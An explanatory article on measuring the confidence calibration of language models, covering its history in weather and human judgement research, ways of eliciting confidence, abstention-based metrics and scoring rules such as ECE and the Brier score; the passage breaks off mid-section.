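# Confidence calibration as a test of what AI systems know about themselves, within and across domains

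## What it means to test self-knowledge by confidence

Confidence calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone assigns to statements and how often those statements turn out to be true. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about thirty of them. Meteorologists and psychologists developed the idea for human judgement. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which can give a probability in words or numbers when asked.

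Some of these probabilities concern the system itself, such as the probability that its last answer was right, that it will repair a piece of software, or that it would refuse a certain request. Comparing them with what happens tests self-knowledge without relying on the system's own word. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call calibration "a form of introspective self-description" in *Position*, a paper on training models to be consistent with their self-descriptions. How much self-knowledge a good score proves is disputed, because a system might score well by judging the questions rather than itself.

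### The four steps

The tester chooses many checkable claims about the system and gets a probability from the system for each one, which is its stated confidence. The tester then finds out which claims are true by marking the answers, running the tasks or watching the behaviour. Finally, the tester checks whether the stated confidence matches the results, for example whether about 80% of the claims that the system rated about 80% likely turned out to be true.

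*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgement, describes much the same method for people. The experimenter collects many probabilities, sorts them into ranges such as .60 to .69, calculates the proportion of true propositions in each range, and plots that proportion against the average probability stated. The resulting calibration curve runs along the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated person.

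Suppose a model answers ten history questions and gives 80% confidence in each answer. If the model is well calibrated, about eight answers should be right. If only six are right, its stated confidence exceeds its success rate by 20 percentage points, and it looks overconfident. This is weak evidence, though, because a perfectly calibrated model with an independent 80% chance on each question would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. If the model had instead answered a hundred questions at 80% confidence and got sixty right, bad luck would be a very poor explanation, because the chance of a result that low would be less than one in ten thousand.

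Real tests require decisions that the small example doesn't show. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and leading models on command-line tasks. The researchers showed each model only the task instruction and asked for its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They asked five times and took the mean, since a model's reply varies from one run to the next. They then compared this mean with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same task, counting attempts that ended in an error as failures. Excluding those attempts would give the same model a higher success rate, and so less measured overconfidence.

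### Why the test needs many claims

Any probability other than 0 or 1 is compatible with either outcome. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that if someone assigns a proposition a probability of .7 and it proves false, that does not invalidate the assessment. But if a judge assigns .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the assessments.

We cannot test a system's calibration with a single fact about it. Suppose a model states with 90% confidence that it has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable values in its network. The developer can check the claim, but either result is only weak evidence about whether the model's 90% claims are true nine times in ten or only half the time. Asking the question again does not help, because it tests the same fact. The parameter count is useful only as one item in a long list of different claims.

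A calibration test needs many items. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says .2 where .35 would be right, and .8 where .7 would be right. On a 100-item test, the probability that this person would appear perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. The items should also be reasonably independent of each other. Their review describes a 1957 experiment in which the psychologist Joe Adams showed forty words to ten people, each word ten times in succession under increasing light. This produced 4,000 confidence judgements, but successive judgements of the same word depend heavily on one another, so Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against reading much into the calibration curve.

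A tester can ask a language model the same question many times without it remembering earlier attempts, which is mostly not possible with human subjects. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, drew thirty answers to each trivia question and treated the share of correct ones as the model's true chance of success on it. If twenty of the thirty were right, the correct confidence for that question was 67%. Repeating a question measures each outcome more finely, but the test still needs different questions, because thirty attempts at one question don't show what 67% means when the model states it about another.

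### What the claims are about

Researchers use this test on three kinds of claims: that an answer the system has given is right, that it will succeed at a task it hasn't tried yet, and that it will behave in a certain way.

When a model judges an answer already given, it is largely judging the outside world. Kadavath and colleagues had models answer a question and then give the probability that the answer was true, which they called P(True). They describe this as "a question about the world". If a model answers that George Washington was the first president of the United States, the truth of that answer is a matter of history, and another model could assess it just as well. The models in the study also had no way to distinguish their own words from words that someone else had supplied.

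Still, a system's own limits affect how well it judges answers. Models of every size in the study were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers may tend to fall near the line where its judgement is uncertain, or that it may be overconfident in its own work. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, makes the same kind of claim when it finishes a job and must say whether the result works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested coding agents on 100 software tasks. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing finished attempts, estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the actual rate was 35%.

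Before a system attempts a question, it has no answer to inspect, so it has to estimate whether it will be able to produce one. Kadavath and colleagues regard this as "really a question about the model", since different models know the answers to different questions. They trained models to estimate this probability, which they called P(IK), for "I know". But they concede in a footnote that a model might learn how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it in particular can answer it.

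It also matters when the model states its confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models for a probability of success before a single-step task, and had them do the task separately. They left out models that reason at length before replying, or switched the reasoning off. With reasoning on, a model can solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning before stating a probability, so its forecast would be a judgement on a finished answer.

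A model's claims about its own behaviour can be tested without an answer key. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model saying that it would refuse one request but not another, which is true or false depending on what the model does. If a model gives itself a 70% chance of refusing each of a hundred different borderline requests, the tester submits the requests and counts the refusals. By contrast, Pres and colleagues note that a model cannot compute the correctness of its answers alone and that testing it requires an external source of truth. They also list a broader claim, that the model's accuracy on mathematics questions is about 70%. Checking this one claim takes many questions, and the result shows the model's average accuracy in mathematics but not whether it can tell which questions it will miss.

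### Calibration, discrimination and domains

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence should turn out true. If only 70% of them do, the system is overconfident, and if 95% do, it is underconfident. Discrimination is a separate property: how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, call this sensitivity, as the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) explains.

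Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. Imagine two agents that each attempt a hundred tasks and succeed at fifty. The first states 50% confidence for every task, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to give it. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that people trained to be calibrated could likewise always respond with the overall proportion of true propositions, which would convey no information. The second agent states 95% for the fifty tasks it will complete and 90% for the fifty it will not. Its discrimination is perfect, but anyone who read these numbers as probabilities would expect about 92 successes and get 50.

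Whether poor discrimination or poor calibration does more harm depends on the decision. Someone choosing which tasks to delegate needs discrimination, and someone estimating how many failures to plan for needs calibration. A person deciding whether one particular task is worth the risk needs both. Poor calibration is easier to repair from outside, because a user who knows the agent's record can replace its stated 95% and 90% with the success rates observed at those levels, but this can't separate tasks that all got the same number.

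Recent models show both patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested overestimated its success rate, yet most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse on both counts in the coding experiments of *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Before attempting the tasks, it estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but its success rate was 22%. Estimates that close to 100% leave almost no room to rate one task as harder than another.

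Calibration can vary by domain. A domain is a set of questions or tasks grouped by subject, type, difficulty or language, and a domain boundary is the line between two such sets, such as trivia and programming, or easy and hard arithmetic. Answers given with 80% confidence might be right 80% of the time on one side of a boundary and 55% of the time on the other, and an average over both sides can hide the difference. In a 1960 listening experiment reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, the psychologist Clarke had five people identify words through noise and rate their confidence. All five appeared well calibrated when Clarke averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident on words that were hard to make out and underconfident on clear ones.

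Language models show a similar pattern on *LifeEval*, a set of questions with four levels of difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' confidence fell as the questions got harder, but by less than their accuracy did. At the hardest level, their average confidence was 34.2%, which was too high. At an easier level, it was 80.5%, but they were right 92.0% of the time.

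### From rain forecasts to language models

Weather forecasters were the first to address this problem. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed adding a number to each forecast to indicate how sure the forecaster was. In Cooke's own records, which Lichtenstein and colleagues cite, forecasts marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time and "doubtful" ones 78.7%.

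Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed a problem at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters who knew how their superiors would score them could shade their forecasts to suit the scoring. Brier proposed a score that removes this incentive, and it is still in use as the Brier score. The paper also compares 85 forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. The forecasts carried information, since it rained more often when they were higher, but the stated probabilities were too high, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Brier thought that even good agreement between forecasts and outcomes would not show that the forecasts were useful unless one also knew how often the forecaster gave probabilities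 near 0 or 100%.

Practice seems to have helped. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce data from 1967 and 1968 in which the Bureau's rain forecasts for the period immediately ahead differed from the observed frequency of rain by only three percentage points on average.

People without such practice did much worse. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported experiments in which volunteers answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. Across sixteen experiments or parts of experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. So people were overconfident on hard material and underconfident on easy material. To test whether expertise improves calibration, they gave graduate students in psychology fifty questions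 from their own subject and fifty from general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each half and were no better calibrated in their own field.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster who issues one forecast a day, learns each outcome, and holds probabilities that obey the laws of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster is so sure. It is also a good reason to check forecasts against outcomes, because good and bad forecasters share this certainty, so it is no evidence of calibration. The theorem also applies to any subset of days picked by a rule that does not look ahead, such as the days that follow a rainy day. A forecaster who is well calibrated over the year can still be poorly calibrated on that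 subset. Calibration within a domain is likewise calibration on a subset, in this case the questions that belong to the domain.

Researchers began studying these questions seriously in language models in 2022. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when it could see the lettered options, and that larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones. They also trained models to predict their own success on trivia questions, then tested them on other kinds of task. The predictions kept some of their ability to separate successes from failures, but were often poorly calibrated.

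Later research has produced mixed results. Liu and colleagues judge that language models generally have weak to moderate sensitivity and that their calibration depends on the task. Models were underconfident on a coaching task in one study and overconfident on several different tasks in another. The models in the second study also had trouble adjusting their confidence afterward to reflect how well they had done, a limitation the researchers did not observe in people.

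## How a confidence is obtained from a model

A model's measured calibration depends partly on how the tester obtains a probability from it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. They measured its expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. When the model stated a confidence along with each answer, the ECE was about 3 percentage points. When the researchers instead showed the model those same answers afterward and asked for the probability that each was true, the ECE was 13 points. Asked this way, the model gave its answers an average probability of 78%, although 91% of them were right.

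Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes as it writes, ask the model for a number, or infer its confidence from what it does.

### The probability of the answer token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:", the tester can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D without asking the model how confident it is. A probability of 0.7 for B is in effect 70% confidence in B.

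In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic began with this method. They tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, that had been trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The largest model was well calibrated on lettered options, even for logic questions that were hard for it and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Putting a few solved examples before the question improved calibration further.

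The lettered format matters because it reduces each possible answer to one token. Without it, the model's probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of any one wording means little. Calibration also became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the largest model chose too rarely. Ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare the options, whereas rejecting all of them requires it to judge each one on its own.

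Training a model as an assistant distorts these probabilities. In a short experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, because such training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. They largely fixed this on three different tests by raising the temperature setting to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities so that a split of 99% to 1% between two options becomes about 86% to 14%.

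Later measurements show that assistant training also harms calibration in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after this training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE rose from about 6 points to 22. Training accounted for 13 of the 16 added points and the chat format for the rest. Calibration worsened even though accuracy rose by about 5 points.

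The method fails more completely when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written "so the answer must be B", B is almost the only sensible next token, so its probability will be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) found that the answer probabilities of models in "thinking" mode were so concentrated that they left little variation to study. Developers also don't always release token probabilities, and Ackerman could not get them for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1.

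### P(True): asking whether an answer is right

P(True) works for answers of any length. The tester shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads off the probability the model assigns to A. Kadavath and colleagues applied it to models' own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and passages with a missing last word.

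Without examples, the models gave typical answers a P(True) near 50%, and calibration was poor. Twenty solved examples made the probabilities reasonably well calibrated but did less to help them separate right answers from wrong ones. The separation was still useful, since answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers in general.

Results improved when the model was first shown other answers it had produced. For instance, the question of whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States came after a list of five of the model's attempts, two of which were Thomas Jefferson. This helped considerably with short answers and less with programs and worked mathematics.

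### P(IK): training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues obtained P(IK), the estimate made before there is any answer to judge, by attaching a small extra output to the model that gives one number after the model has read the question. They trained it using the thirty sampled answers per trivia question described earlier. Each right answer added a copy of the question labelled "I know" to the training data, and each wrong one added a copy labelled "I don't know", so the model learned to predict the proportion of right answers. They also tried having the model write its estimate as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

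On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated. The researchers then tested it on tasks it had not been trained on, and compared it with a version trained on four of the five tasks. They counted a model as knowing an answer if more than half of its thirty attempts were right. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a question the model knows gets a higher P(IK) than one it doesn't; random guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

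| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier | Trained on the first four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination can carry over to a new task when calibration does not. The model trained on trivia was better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't in arithmetic than in trivia, yet its Brier score there was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. On the missing-word task, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and did worse than if it had always said 50%. Most of the errors on unfamiliar tasks were underconfident. Training on more tasks also helped on school mathematics,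 which neither version had trained on, but it changed the estimates from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Good hints toward the solution of a mathematics problem also raised P(IK), misleading hints raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

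Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflected the model or only the difficulty of the question by training two models of the same design and size on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right (46% for A, 48% for B) than on those only the other got right (41% for both). They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting A's. The estimates therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

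### A number stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or as a label such as "low" or "very high". This needs no access to the model's internals, so it works for any model, and it is the only kind of confidence that most users see. The coding agents described earlier gave their forecasts this way.

A model's stated confidence can be very informative. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, confidence stated along with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, though these figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight mistakes, respectively. In other tests, stated confidence hardly varied. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five models, tested on 10,000 reasoning problems, mostly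 stated confidence above 90%, although their accuracy differed considerably. Models also tend to round the numbers they state, as the LifeEval results show.

The wording of the request affects the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, using two prompts that should have been equivalent, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The confidence shifted by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% cutoff in either direction. Rephrasing the request would therefore change which answers users see if they are shown only those rated above 80%.

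Errors in the answer key can be just as misleading, because a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Automatic marking put the two models' accuracy at 86% and 88%. After the researchers checked every apparent mistake by hand and dropped one disputed question, the figures were 91% and 92%. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when a model's answer of eight was correct.

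No method of asking for confidence is best for every model. In the experiments of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, assistant-trained models rated all four options of each question, one at a time. P(True) was better calibrated than stated percentages, with an average ECE of about 29 points compared with 61. Meyer and colleagues found the reverse with DeepSeek Flash. The models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were mostly much smaller than DeepSeek Flash, and three quarters of the answers they rated were wrong, so a tendency to give high numbers would make them overconfident on many more answers.

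### The same answer, presented as someone else's

Unlike the models of 2022, chat models can distinguish their own words from anyone else's, at least on the surface, because the chat format marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this marking affects confidence. They presented the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

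Averaged over the six models, confidence in the "own" answer was higher by 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels. Accuracy was the same in both conditions, so the extra confidence was mostly error. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the ECE by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The "up to 26%" improvement that the paper reports is this last figure, in percentage points of ECE.

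Since only one of the four options could be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, and a higher total means the model is overconfident. Depending on the method, the total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, and its confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. The size of the effect varies a great deal, though. On school mathematics problems, the larger Qwen3 model's stated percentages differed by less than one point between the two presentations.

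Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own process of producing answers, on the assumption that it would not have given an answer unless it was confident. This can't fully explain the effect in the multiple-choice test, where the researchers put every option into the model's turn, including ones it would never have picked. There the effect seems to come from the answer's position in the conversation. Wording may contribute too, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

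The effect is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce, since a chat model's tendency to agree with the user would have raised its confidence in the user's answers. The remedy is easy for a tester who wants accurate probabilities, but it makes the exercise a weaker test of self-knowledge, because the model is now judging an answer presented as someone else's.

### Internal signals and stated confidence

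A model whose stated confidence is badly calibrated may still contain the information to do better. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for that information in the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They measured how often models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got each question right in fifty attempts. Then they trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict this accuracy while the model answered without being asked about its confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy over groups of questions.

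A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right, but hardly uses this information when it states its confidence.

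The angle alone is weak evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular, and two probes at right angles can still give correlated predictions if the activations they read are correlated. The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers added a multiple of a confidence direction to Mistral-7B's activations as it wrote, its average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 65% to 99% or fell to 23%, depending on the sign of the multiple. When they used the accuracy probe to decide how far to shift the stated confidence, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. Some of that gain may come just from fitting the probe to known outcomes, as with P(IK).

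Miao and Ungar also found that it matters whether the model solves the problem and rates its confidence in the same reply. They compared two directions in the model's activations, one separating high from low stated confidence and the other separating high from low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity between them reached +0.26. When it did both at once, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher confidence were associated with lower accuracy. This suggests asking for confidence in a separate step, but that may not help beyond small models. For both of the larger models that Meyer and colleagues tested, confidence stated along with the answer had a lower calibration error than confidence asked for separately.

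### Agreement among repeated samples

A tester can get a confidence without asking for one by giving the model the same question several times and using the share of matching answers. A model that has learned the capital of France will keep answering Paris, while one that is guessing a date is likely to give several different dates. This method needs no answer key, whereas researchers needed one to mark the thirty samples behind P(IK) as right or wrong.

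Agreement between repeated answers can be a misleading measure of confidence because a model can be consistently wrong. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each trivia question and counted how many matched the first. All three matched on four of DeepSeek Flash's nine mistakes and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, well below that of the models' stated confidence, and averaging the two measures brought no reliable benefit. Three extra answers also allow only four possible scores, from zero to three matches. With longer answers, the tester has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

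### Choices that reveal confidence

Researchers can also infer a model's confidence from a decision that should depend on it. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of four points, the threshold is 80%. Psychologists use similar choices to study animals, which cannot report a probability but can skip a trial when they are unsure.

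Ackerman adapted this approach to language models because they are trained on so much human writing about inner states that they can produce convincing self-reports without using any internal information. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. The best policy is to delegate whenever the model is less likely to be right than the teammate. The game starts with 50 practice questions, after which the model is shown how well the teammate did.

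Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, using 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model first took the questions as an ordinary test, which showed which ones it tended to get right. The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right on that test and choosing to answer it, rather than delegate it, in the game. A model could get a positive correlation just by delegating questions that look hard, so the analysis controlled for subject, length and other visible signs of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

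Many models showed a statistically significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. A single right or wrong answer is a crude measure of how sure a model was, so Ackerman also used the spread of its token probabilities in the first test. The correlation with delegation then reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is evidence that the models' choices drew on an internal signal of confidence, though unmeasured cues in the questions could explain part of the correlation.

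The models made poor use of that signal. Nearly 30% of the visible cues that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Some models delegated too little even when their teammate had got every practice question right.

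A model that answers too often may overestimate its chances of being right, or it may estimate them well but tend to answer anyway. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The report notes that either miscalibration or a badly placed threshold for delegating could produce such errors, and that neither would prove that a model can't detect its own confidence.

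### Why abstention rates do not measure calibration

The same ambiguity affects the published figures on how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers and lets models decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it to publish a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals).

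Rates differ widely between current models. The lowest that Artificial Analysis lists include 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. These rates do not necessarily show which models know their limits best.

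But imagine a perfectly calibrated model facing a hundred questions. It is 90% confident on forty of them, 50% on thirty and 10% on the other thirty. Its results depend on how confident it has to be before it answers:

| Answers if confidence is at least | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 51 | 19 | 30 | 39% |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% |

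The model's confidence is the same in all three rows, and only the threshold for answering differs. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, regardless of its calibration. The rate also leaves out correct answers, so a user can't judge from it how far to trust an answer. A model that gets ninety questions right, gets six wrong and declines four has a hallucination rate of 60%, yet 94% of the answers it gives are right. GPT-6.2 Astra has a high rate but also the second-best accuracy on the test.

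Abstention can still provide evidence of discrimination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on a set of factual questions. One declined 52% of them and got 22% right, while the other declined 1% and got 24% right. If the two models knew about the same amount, the first declined mainly questions it would have got wrong. The results don't show how often either model would have been right when it stated 80% confidence, because neither had to state a probability.

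Developers can also move the confidence threshold above which a model answers. OpenAI argues that scoreboards based on accuracy alone reward guessing, since a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. To measure calibration with such a test, evaluators would have to ask for a probability with every answer, or vary the penalty and check whether the model's choices changed accordingly.

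## Scoring confidence within one domain

Once a tester has a stated confidence and an outcome for every question, they can score how well the two match. Suppose a system answers 100 chemistry questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, and 40 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 50, and 30 of those are right. Several measures can summarise this result, and which of two systems scores better can depend on the measure.

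### The reliability diagram and the average gaps

The calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots the proportion of right answers against stated confidence. The chemistry system's 60% answers fall on the diagonal, because 30 out of 50 are right. Its 90% answers fall ten percentage points below the diagonal, because only 80% are right. The system is therefore well calibrated at 60% confidence and overconfident at 90%. Its 90% answers are still right more often than its 60% answers, so its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

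The signed gap is the mean confidence minus the proportion of right answers, so a positive gap means overconfidence. If a system's mean confidence is 75% and it gets 70 of 100 answers right, the signed gap is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05.

The ECE averages the gaps within groups, ignoring their signs and weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. For the chemistry system, this gives 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05.

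The two measures agree here only because neither group is underconfident. If the system had got 35 of its 60% answers right instead of 30, it would have been overconfident by ten points in the 90% group and underconfident by ten in the 60% group. The signed gap would then have been zero and the ECE 0.10. The ECE, however, doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If all fifty of the 90% answers had been right, the ECE would still have been 0.05, although the system would have been underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a signed measure next to the ECE for this reason.

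### Scoring each answer

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), needs no groups. A right answer at 90% confidence costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 60% confidence, the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the chemistry system is

40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5,

so its Brier score is 0.205. The ten confident mistakes account for 8.1 of the 20.5 points.

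The logarithmic score penalizes such mistakes more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30, while a right one scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11. At 60% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.92 and a right one 0.51. The average over the 100 answers is 0.609, and lower is again better.

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence, which makes it awkward for language models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 in 68% of cases, and only 79% of those answers were right. A tester would have to cap its confidence below 100% to get a usable score, and the result would depend heavily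 on the cap. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is never more than 1 per answer.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The chemistry system's 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 of these pairs (40 × 20), and the wrong answer does in 300 (30 × 10). The other 1,000 are ties and count half, so the AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100 = 0.619.

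### A system that always says 70%

A hypothetical second system gives the same 100 answers but states 70% confidence in each. Its ECE is zero, since 70% of its answers are right. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

This system has a better ECE than the first one, although only the first gives any sign of which answers to check. The second system needs only its average score in chemistry to get a perfect ECE, and a developer could have written that number into its instructions. So a low ECE is not evidence that a system knows anything about its individual answers.

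The problem is worse when a system is usually right. A model that gets 96% of its answers right and always states 98% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists this as a known limitation of the measure but still reports ECE because earlier work did.

Simple agreement between a model's self-assessment and its results has the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes or no matched its performance on 90.7% of the questions, more than GPT-5.2 (84.7%) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81.9%). But Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have matched more often by always saying yes, as would the other two models.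 On a measure of discrimination where zero is chance, Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does rank the chemistry system (0.205) above the constant one (0.21), but only just. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to split the score into three parts that explain such results:

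Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

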